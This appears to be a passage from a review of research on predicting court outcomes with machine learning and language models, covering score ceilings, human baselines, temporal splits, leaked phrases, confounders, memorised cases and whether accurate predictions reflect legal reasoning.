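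Larger panels should make close cases more predictable. If each judge independently had a 60 per cent chance of voting for a violation, a majority would find one 65 per cent of the time with three judges, 71 per cent with seven and 80 per cent with 17. Judges who deliberate together do not vote independently, so the real effect may be smaller. The court also sends its hardest cases to the largest panel, which should make that panel's decisions harder to predict.

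A perfect reader of the facts can also lose points when a label is wrong or the facts do not settle the outcome. In *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024), three legal experts marked the passages that supported or opposed the outcome in 108 Swiss cases. They received the complete judgements, partly because the same passage can count for or against an appeal depending on how the court interprets it. Their annotations helped evaluate models that see only the facts.

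For prison terms, the ceiling also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that judges with the same file would choose 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 months, each equally often. If terms are scored by class and a new class begins at 12 months, the best possible answer is right three times in five. The *CAIL2018* competition's formula, with natural logarithms, gives a prediction of 12 months full marks for all five terms. The ceiling is 60 per cent under the first rule and 100 per cent under the second, although the judges disagree to the same extent. An accuracy of 46 per cent on prison terms could therefore be close to the best possible score or far from it.

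Predicting a range would be more informative than predicting a single term. If a model gives a term an 80 per cent chance of falling between 9 and 15 months, researchers can check whether such ranges contain the court's term about 80 per cent of the time. Among models that pass this check, the one with the narrowest ranges has learned the most. Giving models details about the court may narrow the ranges further. Zambrano describes a Chinese study that trained a separate model on each province's criminal cases and found that the models predicted different sentences for the same facts.

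### How well people do

The highest achievable score is unknown. Human scores are a practical substitute, but only if people and models are given the same text. The table compares an Indian and a Brazilian study with the American class-action experiment.

| Cases | People read | Model read | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 Indian appeals | Facts and the court's reasoning | Facts, in some runs with law and arguments | 94% agreement | F1 of 0.70 to 0.74 |
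| 690 Brazilian appeals | Trial court's decision | Trial court's decision | MCC of 0.13 | MCC of 0.34 |
| 200 US class actions | Complaint | Complaint | 53% accuracy | 63% accuracy |

The Indian cases come from the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC). *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) describes how five legal experts marked the passages that explain the decision in each of the 56 judgements. Nigam and colleagues say that language models have yet to reach the experts' 94 per cent. But their own models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, did not receive the court's reasoning, so part of the gap is due to the missing text.

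A better comparison is with the model from the original ILDC study, which also read more than the facts. Zambrano lists its accuracy as 77.8 per cent. The difference is about 16 points, but the model was scored on a much larger test set, and each of the 56 cases counts for almost two points in the experts' score. The experts' task was also unusual for forecasting, because lawyers advising a client whose appeal is still pending cannot read the court's reasoning. *Vichara* reused the 56 cases in 2026.

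*Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* (de Menezes-Neto and Clementino, 2022) tested whether models could beat professionals at predicting the results of small-claims appeals in Brazil. Five federal judges and 17 judicial clerks, who had worked in the federal courts for 11 years on average, made predictions from the same text as the models, the trial court's decision. The appeal panels affirm 79 per cent of decisions, so the study uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which gives no credit for always predicting the same result.

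To interpret these scores, suppose the panel reverses 20 of 100 decisions and a forecaster also predicts 20 reversals, x of them correctly. The MCC is then (x − 4) / 16. The experts' 0.125 corresponds to six correctly predicted reversals, and the model's 0.337 to between nine and ten, where chance would give four. Even the model would be right in only about 79 of the 100 cases, while a program that always answered "affirm" would be right in 80.

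The model's lead over the experts is fairly secure, since the 99 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (0.24 to 0.43 for the model, 0.02 to 0.23 for the experts). The weakest model scored 0.186, which is below the top of the experts' interval, although De Menezes-Neto and Clementino state that all their models exceeded it.

The researchers argue that the experts were doing familiar work, because court staff often give such opinions. But a panel that hears an appeal also reads the parties' arguments, which neither the experts nor the models had. The models had also learned from 612,961 appeals with known results, whereas a trial court's clerk may seldom learn how a case turned out. Only one expert assessed each appeal, so the study cannot show how often experts disagree, which would have given some indication of the highest achievable score.

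People can also outperform models. On about 450 US Supreme Court cases, players of the forecasting game FantasySCOTUS collectively reached 80.8 per cent accuracy, according to Zambrano's review, while most of the models he lists scored between 70 and 75 per cent. The players chose to make forecasts and could presumably use anything public before the decision, which is closer to a lawyer's normal position than working from a single document. A human score is therefore a floor or ceiling only for people given the same text and task.

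### Random and chronological splits

Many early studies assigned cases to the training and test sets at random. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino object that two similar cases are more likely to end the same way if courts decide them at about the same time. With a random split, a model can learn from cases decided in the same month as a test case or later.

A change in the law could lower a model's accuracy. Suppose a model is right in 85 per cent of cases, and a new leading decision then reverses the outcome in one case in ten. With two possible outcomes, the model is right in 15 per cent of the reversed cases, and its overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 15, or 78 per cent. A random split would put some of the new cases in the training set, so the model could learn the new rule from them.

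Changes in the caseload can lower a score even when the law stays the same. In the German part of the Swiss benchmark, the court approved 24 per cent of the training appeals and 20 per cent of the test appeals. Model A, from the invented test set of 100 appeals, correctly identifies 60 per cent of approvals and 85 per cent of dismissals. If the approval rate were 24 per cent, its macro-F1 would be 0.72 instead of 0.71, while always predicting dismissal would be 76 per cent accurate instead of 80. The mix of cases also changed. Insurance law makes up 15 per cent of the German cases but is absent from the test set, perhaps because the court reorganised its chambers.

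Results on European Court of Human Rights cases are consistent with the expectation that later cases are harder to predict, but do not prove it. The 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues reported 79 per cent accuracy with random splits, but on a small, evenly balanced set of finished judgements. Medvedeva and McBride report that accuracy on communicated cases was 75 per cent in one study and 65 to 68 per cent in a later one, which tested each year separately and had less data. Because the studies differ in these other ways, it is impossible to say how many percentage points of the difference in accuracy are due to the split.

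Testing by year also shows how unstable a score is. H-BERT's score dropped sharply on the final judgements of 2020, and a random split would have hidden that drop in a single average. The share of each outcome in the test set matters too, because a balanced set puts the baseline at 50 per cent however often the court finds a violation. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) recommends keeping the proportions expected in future cases, and found no earlier study of this court that had done so.

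The Swiss scores hardly declined. The macro-F1 for German was about 70 on the validation cases from 2015 and 2016, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training, and 68.5 on the test cases from 2017 to 2020. Within the test years it fell by about two points. Niklaus and colleagues point out that four years is a short period. For the larger Swiss benchmark in *One Law, Many Languages*, Stern, Vishvaksenan and colleagues (2023) trained on cases up to 2015 and tested on cases from 2018 to 2022, partly to include the pandemic. They suspect that the long gap makes the task harder.

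The Brazilian models did not get worse over time either. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino trained on appeals up to March 2018 and expected performance to decline over the next two years, but the monthly MCC stayed fairly stable and reached 0.56 in February 2020. They split the later appeals at random into validation and test sets, so they chose their settings using cases from the same months as the test cases, which may have helped a little. The affirmation rate was also steady, and two thirds of the courts' cases concern social security or assistance, where rules may change less than elsewhere.

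To measure the effect of the split itself, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same number of cases, once using only older cases and once including cases from the test period, and then test both versions on the same set of recent cases. Neither the Swiss nor the Brazilian study did this.

Pu and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of time from the effect of changes in the caseload. They trained their models on judgements up to July 2019 and tested them on judgements from December 2021 to March 2026. They then picked out 1,000 test cases whose combined features resemble those of the earlier cases. On these, the best model's average error was 16.5 per cent lower than that of always predicting the median, compared with 7.5 per cent lower on the other 1,897 cases from the same years. Much of the difficulty with recent cases therefore seems to come from differences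 in the kinds of cases, rather than from their date alone.

Newer language models had the same difficulty. Pu and colleagues also prompted models released in 2026, including GPT-5.4, and in some runs gave them up to five similar earlier cases with the court's reasons for those awards. The best of these models, the small Qwen3.5-9B, was prompted without any earlier cases and still did worse than the decision trees.

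## Leaked outcomes, confounders and memorised cases

A model can beat every baseline for reasons that have nothing to do with law. Its input may contain *leaked phrases*, which reveal the outcome. If a summary of a dispute mentions that the claim "was struck out", a model can predict that the worker lost without any knowledge of employment law.

Other features, such as the country, the court or the length of the text, are correlated with the outcome but don't reveal it in themselves. In one dataset of human rights cases, the word "represented" appears in 68 per cent of the cases labelled "no violation" and 17 per cent of those labelled "violation", because of how the court lays out its documents. Researchers often call all such features *confounders*, although in statistics a confounder has to influence both the text and the outcome.

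A language model's training data may also include accounts of the decision. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, describe a disability benefits appeal by a claimant named Hargress, which the court rejected in early 2018. They asked a model to predict the result using only information from before 29 December 2017. The model gave Hargress a zero chance of winning, and all the evidence it listed described the court's decision.

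### The UK Employment Tribunal study

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* tests for leaked phrases in 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgements of the UK Employment Tribunal. The models predict a win, a loss or another outcome for each claim. DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model, labelled 32,030 claims for training. A human expert with access to the full judgements labelled the other 1,128 for testing, and the two sets share no judgements.

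Instead of the judgements, the models being tested read a description of the claim, typically a few words long, and a summary of the facts, about 80 words long, both produced by a language model. The instructions for the summaries were meant to keep the outcome out, but in 289 of the test claims (25.6 per cent), at least one of two annotators found that the text revealed it.

A simple linear classifier that counts three-word phrases achieved the best macro-F1, about 0.62, while DeepSeek scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five. The annotators, law PhD students who specialise in employment law, scored about 0.51 with the same text. All but one of the trained classifiers did better on the claims with a leaked outcome than on the rest. The exception counted single words, so it could not treat a phrase such as "judgment for claimant" as a unit.

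To find out how much the leaks mattered, the researchers used DeepSeek to check the 5,000 three-word phrases the best classifier relied on. It flagged 200 as revealing the outcome explicitly or by implication, including "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The researchers then trained and tested the classifier with and without these phrases.

| Phrases in training | Phrases in testing | Macro-F1 |
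|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| All 5,000 | Without the flagged 200 | 60.85 |
| Without the flagged 200 | Without the flagged 200 | 61.62 |
| Only the flagged 200 | Only the flagged 200 | 56.07 |

The researchers conclude that leaked phrases inflate scores, but that useful information remains without them.

### Whether the tribunal scores are inflated

The last row of the table is the best evidence for inflation. With three outcomes, random guessing in proportion to the labels scores about 33. So 4 per cent of the phrases gave nearly four fifths of the full classifier's improvement over guessing. The full classifier also gave very large weights to flagged phrases more often than to other phrases.

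However, the human result suggests that many of these phrases do not reveal the outcome to a reader. The PhD students, who saw the phrases in context, scored about five points lower than a classifier that saw only the phrases. If the phrases openly stated who won, the students should have done at least as well. The classifier had the advantage of 32,030 labelled examples, so it could learn how often each phrase goes with each outcome. It could also learn the conventions of the label scheme, which counts withdrawn and settled claims as losses.

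"Unauthorised deduction from", one of the flagged phrases that most strongly predict a win, is probably ordinary information about the claim rather than leakage. It is the beginning of "unauthorised deduction from wages", a common type of claim. A worker knows the type of claim before the tribunal decides, so a forecast can fairly use it. Such claims may succeed more often than others because payslips can prove them. "Sought to amend" may likewise describe a request that the claimant made long before the ruling. The score of 56.07 therefore combines leakage with ordinary information in unknown proportions.

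Hiding the phrases at test time lowered the score by only 1.42 points, which suggests that the inflation is small, but only if the list of phrases is nearly complete. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's three categories (explicit leakage, implicit leakage and none). DeepSeek's labels for whether a phrase was leakage at all matched the professor's on 53 per cent of the sample, barely above the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, and the PhD candidate's on 67 per cent. The two reviewers agreed on 73 per cent, so part of the problem is that people differ on what counts as a leak.

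The researchers argue that the experiments need a list that covers most of the strong cues, even if it includes some harmless phrases. But the check is weak evidence of coverage, because only ten of the 30 phrases came from the 4,800 that DeepSeek had not flagged. If 5 per cent of those 4,800 were leaks, the list would have missed 240 phrases, more than it contains. A random sample of ten would still include no leaks 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10).

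Phrases also overlap. "The claimant failed to prove" contains "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to prove". If a list includes only one of these, the others may give the classifier the same cue.

### Whether useful signal remains

The argument that signal remains depends on the classifier that was never given the 200 flagged phrases. It scored 61.62, only 0.65 points below the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 1,128 test claims. The phrases were evidently not necessary for that score. The classifier may have used the type of claim and the facts of the dispute instead, or leaks that DeepSeek missed.

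The scores on claims where neither annotator found a leak are more informative because they do not depend on DeepSeek's list. These scores were lower, but leakage may not explain all of the difference. A summary that mentions a claim being struck out probably comes from a case with a clear procedural ending, which might be easier to predict even without the leak. The written instructions also asked annotators to mark explicitly revealed outcomes, so subtler cues may remain in the claims where they found no leak.

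Both conclusions are therefore partly right. Some of the score comes from leaks, since the trained classifiers generally did better where people had found leaks. The masking experiment does not show how much, and the score of 61.62 without the flagged phrases does not measure legal skill. A list made by several legal experts would give a firmer answer, as would a control experiment that removed 200 equally influential phrases unrelated to the outcome.

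### Looking for the answer without a model

When the label is a fixed word, a simpler test is to search the document for it. Ovcharov (2026), in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, built classification tasks from the court registries of France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, then wrote a program that only searches the start of each document for the names of the possible answers. One task is to distinguish Dutch judgments from opinions by the Procurator General, an adviser to the Supreme Court. The program classified 96 per cent of these documents correctly, compared with 50 per cent for the majority baseline.

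All nine language models scored 99 per cent or more on the same task. Ovcharov then replaced the names of the answers with a neutral marker and ran the models again. Qwen3 32B's score fell from 99.8 to 52.3 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell by only 0.1 points. The leak had hidden a difference of nearly 50 points between the two models.

According to Ovcharov, models that still succeed after masking recognise the Procurator General's office from its name in the metadata. Masking removed the leaked word but left a confounder, the institution that wrote the document, so Sonnet 5's result doesn't show that it understood the legal difference between the documents.

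Only one of Ovcharov's tasks involves predicting the outcome of a case. It uses the facts sections of French decisions, nearly all from the highest court for civil and criminal matters, and has seven possible outcomes. The search program did no better on this task than the majority baseline of 32 per cent, while the best model, Sonnet 5, reached 44.2 per cent. A search for label names cannot detect subtler leaks, such as a description that makes one side's evidence sound weak, but it takes almost no effort and would find the most obvious ones.

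### Confounders in human rights cases

Masking is harder when nobody knows in advance which features to remove. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for such features in about 11,000 human rights cases labelled "violation" or "no violation". The training set has 3,551 cases with a violation and 3,549 without. Of those without, 2,608 are inadmissible, often because the applicant missed a deadline or had not yet tried the national courts.

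In the court's judgements, the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer appear in a separate section on procedure, which the dataset omits. Inadmissibility decisions have no such section, so the facts begin with a standard sentence saying who represented the applicant. Their paragraph numbers also start lower. The first number in the text averages 1.8 in the "no violation" cases and 6.1 in the others.

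These incidental layout features predict the label well. Based on the published shares, a rule that answered "no violation" whenever the word "represented" appeared, and "violation" otherwise, would be right in about 75 per cent of the training cases. Inserting the word into the facts of a case with a violation reversed the prediction of trained neural networks.

A version of BERT adapted to legal texts had a macro-F1 of 81.23 on the original test set. When Santosh and colleagues removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the same model's score fell to 51.16, about the level of random guessing. They then trained a new model on texts without the numbers, and it scored 82.67.

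The UK tribunal classifier also recovered after retraining. Recovery shows that a model didn't need the removed feature, but it doesn't show what the model used instead. The retrained human rights model scored slightly higher than the original, but its input still contained the word "represented", along with clues to the country and the length of the text, so it may have relied on other shortcuts.

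To find more of these features, Santosh and colleagues trained small decision trees to predict the outcome from single words, then repeatedly removed the words the trees had used and trained new trees on the rest. An expert on the court sorted the collected words into legally relevant and irrelevant ones, which takes an expert far less time than marking up thousands of cases. For the violation label, the irrelevant words were "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph".

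The next step was *adversarial training*. A neural network first turns the text into a list of numbers, from which one component predicts the outcome. Santosh and colleagues added further components that try to predict the country, the length of the text and the presence of the irrelevant words from the same numbers. Training adjusts the part of the network that reads the text to minimise

error on the outcome − λ × error on the confounder,

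with one such term for each confounder. The setting λ determines how much weight the confounder gets. The network thus learns numbers that are useful for predicting the outcome but from which the country, for example, is hard to recover.

The table shows results for predicting whether there was any violation and for predicting which articles the court found violated. The second task uses the *LexGLUE* cases, none of which are inadmissible. "Overlap" is the share of the model's most influential paragraphs that an expert had also marked as relevant.

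| Model | Any violation, macro-F1 | Any violation, overlap | Articles violated, macro-F1 | Articles violated, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs chosen at random | – | 28.22 | – | 36.65 |
| Original | 81.23 | 29.73 | 58.80 | 40.10 |
| Trained without paragraph numbers | 82.67 | 31.53 | 58.35 | 41.93 |
| Also trained against country, length and words | 81.53 | 34.48 | 58.06 | 45.95 |

The original model had a macro-F1 above 80 on the violation label, but the paragraphs that most influenced its predictions matched the expert's choices little better than randomly chosen paragraphs would. Adversarial training improved the overlap in both tasks and barely lowered macro-F1. However, the improvements are small, and the overlap figures have standard errors of about three points because they come from only 25 test cases for the first task and 50 for the second. Santosh and colleagues suspect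 that the model began relying partly on other irrelevant features that their method had not found.

It is also debatable which features are irrelevant. The expert counted a word as relevant only if it could form part of a legal argument by itself. This rule excluded "arrested" and "detained" when predicting the violated articles, although Article 5 of the Convention protects people against unlawful detention and a lawyer would certainly want to know that the applicant had been detained.

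Using the country as an input raises a similar difficulty. No judge should find a violation merely because the case is against a particular government, but some governments have lasting problems, such as overcrowded prisons, that make certain violations more likely. A model that cannot use the country may therefore lose legitimate information, though it would be fairer to a state whose case differs from the usual pattern. Whether to include the country depends on the model's purpose. Someone estimating an applicant's chances may want to include it, but a court should not.

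### Decisions the model has already read

Masking and adversarial training are not designed for models that remember a case's result. Courts publish their decisions, and newspapers and law firms discuss them, so the training data of large language models probably includes many of the cases in older benchmarks. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* reports early experiments in which models had memorised human rights cases, especially famous ones.

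One test for memorisation is to disguise the case. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (Arvin, 2025) applies this test to CaseHOLD, a benchmark of passages from American judgements that cite an earlier case. The model has to choose which of five legal rules the court cited the earlier case for. Arvin replaced the names and citations in each passage with invented ones and left the legal discussion unchanged. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88 per cent of its answers stayed the same.

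Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, extended the test to newer models and added a version that shows the citation without the passage. A model that still chooses the right rule more often than chance must have learned something about the cited case. Demir concludes that the models have learned much of the case law but do not depend on that knowledge for this task.

That is reassuring for CaseHOLD, where the passage usually contains enough to work out the answer. Outcome prediction is different because the facts may leave the result open, and a memorised decision would then settle it. Changing the names also does less to disguise a case when the input is a full account of the facts. A model trained on text about *Moffatt v. Air Canada* would probably recognise a dispute over a chatbot and a bereavement fare whatever the parties were called.

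Zhang and colleagues instead examine the reasons a model gives. They split its explanation into single statements and find when each first became public. They then measure how much each statement contributes to the prediction by having the model predict again from different subsets of them. They report the share of the total contribution that comes from statements nobody could have known at the chosen date.

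In the Hargress case, this share was 100 per cent. After a checking step removed the leaked statements, the model gave Hargress a 15 per cent chance of winning, based on the earlier proceedings and the usual deference of appeal courts. Zhang and colleagues score a forecast as 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of a win and y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The recalled answer scores 1 and the revised forecast 0.98, so it is hard to tell them apart by score alone.

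Recall seems to have mattered little across 100 recent US Supreme Court cases. When the model was only told to ignore later information, 11.7 per cent of the contribution came from leaked statements and the average score was 0.815. When it also had to check its statements and replace the leaked ones, the average score was 0.813. If petitioners won 68 per cent of these cases, as in one of the earlier studies of the court, always giving them a 68 per cent chance would score about 0.78. A model that remembered most of the decisions should have scored far higher than 0.815.

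The method detects recall only when it appears in the explanation. The model had instructions to leave out anything from after the date, so it might omit a remembered ruling from its list of evidence even if that ruling influenced the probability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks block remembered information without removing it from the model.

### Testing on decisions made after training

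The usual remedy is to test a model only on decisions that became public after its *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends, because it cannot have memorised them. Researchers can also compare scores on cases from before and after the cutoff. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from programming, where the original GPT-4 solved most competition problems from before its September 2021 cutoff but failed on later ones. They consider such a drop strong evidence of memorisation, but warn that the absence of a drop does not rule it out. Developers rarely disclose their training data, and later updates to a model may add newer material.

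Scores can also change at the cutoff for other reasons, so it helps to include models with different cutoffs. Ovcharov compared nine models on European court decisions dated up to 2023 and from 2025 onwards. All nine scored lower on the recent decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. Two had published cutoffs before 2025, so they could not have seen the recent decisions. If memorisation had caused the decline, these two should have lost more than models trained on later data. They lost 2.1 and 2.4 points, well within the range of the others, and Sonnet 5, one of the newest models, lost the most. The decline was probably due to changes in the decisions themselves. Most of these tasks concern the type of document or court, so the result may not apply to predicting outcomes, where a remembered ruling would be more useful.

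Changes in the law can distort the comparison much more. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), nine model configurations all scored above 0.70 on cases governed by the new version of a law and below 0.25 on cases governed by the old one. If a benchmark's older cases fall under repealed rules, a model may do badly on them even if it has memorised some of the results. These errors could offset the gain from memorisation and leave no visible drop in scores at the cutoff.

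Recent cases are also scarce. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tests GPT-5.4 on 30 human rights cases that became public from April 2025 onwards. The model's knowledge cutoff was 31 August 2025, so about half of the cases could have been in its training data. The researchers call this a circular trade-off, since only an older and weaker model would have a cutoff before all the cases. Each new model release also increases the risk that existing test cases were in the training data.

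The published accuracy covers 22 of these cases. With two of the three prompts, GPT-5.4 was right in 77 per cent of them, as often as a program that always answers "violation". With the third, it got one more case right. There is no sign that the model benefited from remembering the outcomes, but with so few cases the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so the experiment could not have detected a moderate benefit.

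Search access can undo the precaution. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 827 general forecasting questions, all resolved after the models' cutoffs, and let them search for web pages from before a given date. Later information still accounted for 16.7 to 18.5 per cent of the contribution to the predictions, because websites give unreliable dates and update old pages. In the Hargress case, a date-filtered search returned court records that contained the ruling.

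Using cases with a late decision date does not remove confounders, or leaked phrases in court-written facts like those given to GPT-5.4. Forecasting pending cases, the test that Medvedeva and McBride prefer, would prevent recall, leaked rulings and search results from influencing the score, but a model could still do well by learning which countries usually lose.

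## What a correct outcome shows about legal reasoning

*Legal reasoning* means applying legal rules to established facts to reach a result, with reasons that justify it, and a prediction can be correct without it. Someone who knows which countries usually lose at the European Court of Human Rights can forecast many of its judgements without knowing what the Convention requires. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal member found that the evidence established each of the five elements of negligent misrepresentation. A program that predicted "mostly granted" because small claims against airlines tend to succeed would match the outcome without considering any of those elements.

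### From matching outcomes to reasoning

The argument that a high score shows legal reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Court decisions result from legal reasoning.
2. The model matches court decisions in cases it has not seen.
3. The model therefore reasons legally.

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because several rules can give the same answers in common cases, and a label records the court's answer but not the reasons for it.

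Suppose the law gives a buyer a refund if the goods were defective and the buyer reported the defect within two months. A model has learned only the first condition, so it predicts a refund whenever the goods were defective. The table shows its predictions for 100 invented claims.

| Type of claim | Claims | Court | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective goods, reported in time | 60 | refund | refund |
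| Goods not defective | 35 | no refund | no refund |
| Defective goods, reported late | 5 | no refund | refund |

The model predicts the correct outcome in 95 of 100 claims. Always answering "refund" would be correct in 60, so the model achieves 0.88 of the possible gain over that baseline. Yet it applies the wrong legal rule and gets every claim that depends on the deadline wrong. New test cases would not reveal the mistake as long as late reports stay rare. The labels don't reveal it either, because "no refund" covers both claims without a defect and claims reported late.

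Another model might apply both conditions but misread the evidence about the defect in five claims, and it would also score 95 per cent. A researcher could tell the two models apart by taking claims about defective goods and changing only the date of the report. The model that does not apply the deadline would give the same answer every time, so it would score 50 per cent if half of these claims were late.

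Trained neural networks can also perform very accurately without learning a complete set of correct rules, as Bench-Capon found in a 1993 experiment that he cites in *Legal Cases*. A score is evidence of legal reasoning only to the extent that a model without such reasoning would have scored lower on the same cases.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023), in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning*, give a cruder example from human rights cases. They ask which design choices in prediction research are legally reasonable, and do not address justification. One of their systems combined nine classifiers, each trained on one article of the Convention, and predicted a violation if any of the nine did. It predicted a violation in 99.5 per cent of the test cases and was right in 91.2 per cent, because about 91 per cent of the cases were violations. They therefore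 recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of accuracy.

Outcome scores can also be higher for a model that gives less information about the grounds for its predictions. A combination of specialist classifiers, one for each article, at least identifies the article behind a predicted violation, which is the first part of a legal reason. A single classifier trained on cases about all articles does not, but with most types of model it was clearly better at predicting whether there was any violation. This was partly because each specialist was trained only on cases about its own article, so its predictions for other cases were more or less arbitrary. When Steging and colleagues added some of those other cases to the specialists' training data as non-violations, the combination improved with three of the four types of model.

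They also compared splits, which the Swiss and Brazilian studies did not, and kept the training sets the same size. On cases about Article 6, the right to a fair trial, three of the four types of model did worse when they learned only from earlier cases. The difference was much smaller for test years from 2000 onwards. The labels all come from the court's own records, so the experiments show how well models match the court's decisions under more and less realistic conditions, but not why they match.

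The first premise is also disputable. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, describe a long tradition of "realist" commentators who think judges' stated reasons hide the real ones. If the realists are even partly right, a model that learned a judge's habits would predict more outcomes correctly than one that applied the law perfectly.

### Whether a prediction needs reasons

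For some purposes, a prediction without reasons may be enough. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that lawyers study the prediction of what courts will do. A client deciding whether to sue wants to know the likely result, and on this view legal rules are useful because they help predict it. If a statistical model predicts it better, the client has little reason to object that the model cannot explain its predictions.

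Researchers who predict outcomes from text often justify their work in similar terms. Aletras and colleagues, whose 2016 study started the text-based task, suggested that a prediction system could help lawyers and judges find patterns behind certain outcomes, and help the human rights court deal first with applications that probably involve a violation.

Researchers can also use prediction to study judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trains a separate model for each magistrate judge who decides on bail for minor offences in Harris County, Texas, to find out whether the judges rely on the same variables and treat similar cases alike. The models' failures are as interesting as their successes, because they may point to decisions based on individual circumstances missing from the court data.

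Pasquale and Cashwell accept that prediction can work without understanding. They write that an analysis of 10,000 past storm clouds may predict the path of the next one better than a trained meteorologist can. But they object to treating judges the same way, which they call a "jurisprudence of behaviorism" that takes in facts and produces decisions without any need for persuasion.

Their best example concerns the plan to prioritise applications. In the 2016 study, the group of words that best predicted the outcome under Article 8 included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". A court that sorted its applications with such a model might put cases about sons ahead of cases about daughters, or Russians ahead of Poles. It would then treat people according to a category with no legal relevance instead of hearing each case on its merits.

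They also suggest, less convincingly, that enough data about judges' breakfasts and shirt buttons could raise accuracy from 50 to 79 per cent too. A model can fit such coincidences in its training cases, but an accidental pattern should disappear on unseen cases. The word "russian" is more troubling because it may well still be associated with the outcome in new cases, even though it is not a legal ground.

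*On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) concludes that a prediction can help a judge who is deciding a case only if it comes with a legal justification, and that the judge should then give weight only to the justification. *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* makes a related argument. Even if 80 per cent of cases with a certain prediction ended in the plaintiff's favour, it doesn't follow that the plaintiff in the current case should win, because the judge always knows more about the case than the predicted outcome.

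Bench-Capon adds that researchers may be content with 80 per cent accuracy, but a court that wrongly decided one case in five would be unacceptable. A judge who decides a hard case may also create a rule for later cases, and past outcomes cannot show whether that rule is good.

The two sides are closest on advice to clients. Pasquale and Cashwell do not deny that a reliable forecast would be useful. They worry that richer litigants will get better forecasts, and that lawyers will stop bringing a whole class of good cases because past judges were biased against it. They want lawyers who use such tools in litigation to tell the judge and the other side. The two sides clearly disagree about deciding cases, since a losing party is entitled to reasons and a probability is not a reason. Setting a court's priorities falls between these two uses. It does not decide who wins, but an applicant who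 waits years longer because of an irrelevant word has a fair complaint.

### Comparing a model's grounds with an expert's

One way to check the reasoning behind a predicted outcome is to ask experts which passages matter and test whether the model relies on them. Santosh and colleagues had a lawyer and two law students mark the supporting and opposing passages in the 108 Swiss appeals mentioned earlier, half of which had succeeded. The marking took five months, and the rest of the facts counted as neutral.

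Santosh and colleagues then deleted between one and four sentences of the same kind from the facts and measured how the model's confidence changed. They counted the deleted text as supporting the prediction if confidence fell and as opposing it if confidence rose. They repeated this thousands of times on 74 of the appeals, using several versions of BERT from earlier work on the Swiss benchmark.

The table compares macro-F1 for predicting outcomes with F1 for recognising supporting passages ("match"). The last row is the estimated match if deletions raised or lowered the confidence at random, based on the published number of passages of each kind.

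| Training | German, outcome | German, match | French, outcome | French, match | Italian, outcome | Italian, match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each language separately | 69.1 | 15.1 | 71.8 | 40.2 | 67.8 | 11.2 |
| Three languages together | 68.7 | 27.0 | 70.8 | 48.5 | 70.6 | 18.8 |
| Together, with translated cases | 70.6 | 22.0 | 71.6 | 45.7 | 71.2 | 19.7 |
| Random changes | – | about 16 | – | about 44 | – | about 4 |

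In German and French, training on all three languages together slightly lowered the outcome score but brought the model's grounds closer to the experts'. Adding translated cases then raised the outcome score but made the grounds match less well. Someone choosing a German or French model by its outcome score would therefore have passed over the one whose grounds best matched the experts'.

Supporting passages are much more common in the French test than in the German one, which is mostly why the French models seem to agree with experts far more than the German models do. The German and French models trained on a single language did no better than random changes would. No model's F1 reached 4 in any language for passages that opposed the decision, which were also the passages on which the experts agreed least.

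Models can match the experts poorly without reasoning badly, because the experts, unlike the models, had read the whole judgement and marked what mattered to the court. The scoring also classes a deleted passage as support or opposition if removing it changes a model's confidence even slightly, although most of these passages were neutral. However, the models clearly based some predictions on the wrong information. Replacing the name of the lower court, about seven words in a 350-word text, sometimes reversed a prediction.

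These models are small by current standards, and newer ones may do better. The marks are a step towards testing reasons, because they record which facts supported the outcome. They still take the court's decision as their reference point, since an expert who thought the court was wrong had no way to say so.

### Recognising a wrong judgement

A model that can apply the law should be able to detect when a court has misapplied it. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 8,700 annotated Chinese criminal judgements, some unchanged and some with an error in the charge, the prison term or the fine. The model must detect any error in a judgement, classify it and correct it.

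Three graduate students inserted the errors after a prosecutor explained the common types. In one case, a man took a deposit for building land he had no right to sell and borrowed money using other people's documents. The court convicted him of contract fraud and sentenced him to three years and six months in prison and a fine of 5,000 yuan. The altered version changes the crime to ordinary fraud, the prison term to three years and nine months, and the fine to 80,000 yuan. To create errors of this kind, the students copied the reasoning and sentence from a similar case whose charge is easily confused with the correct one. For other errors, they moved a prison term or fine outside the legal range, or raised a sentence by ignoring a mitigating factor.

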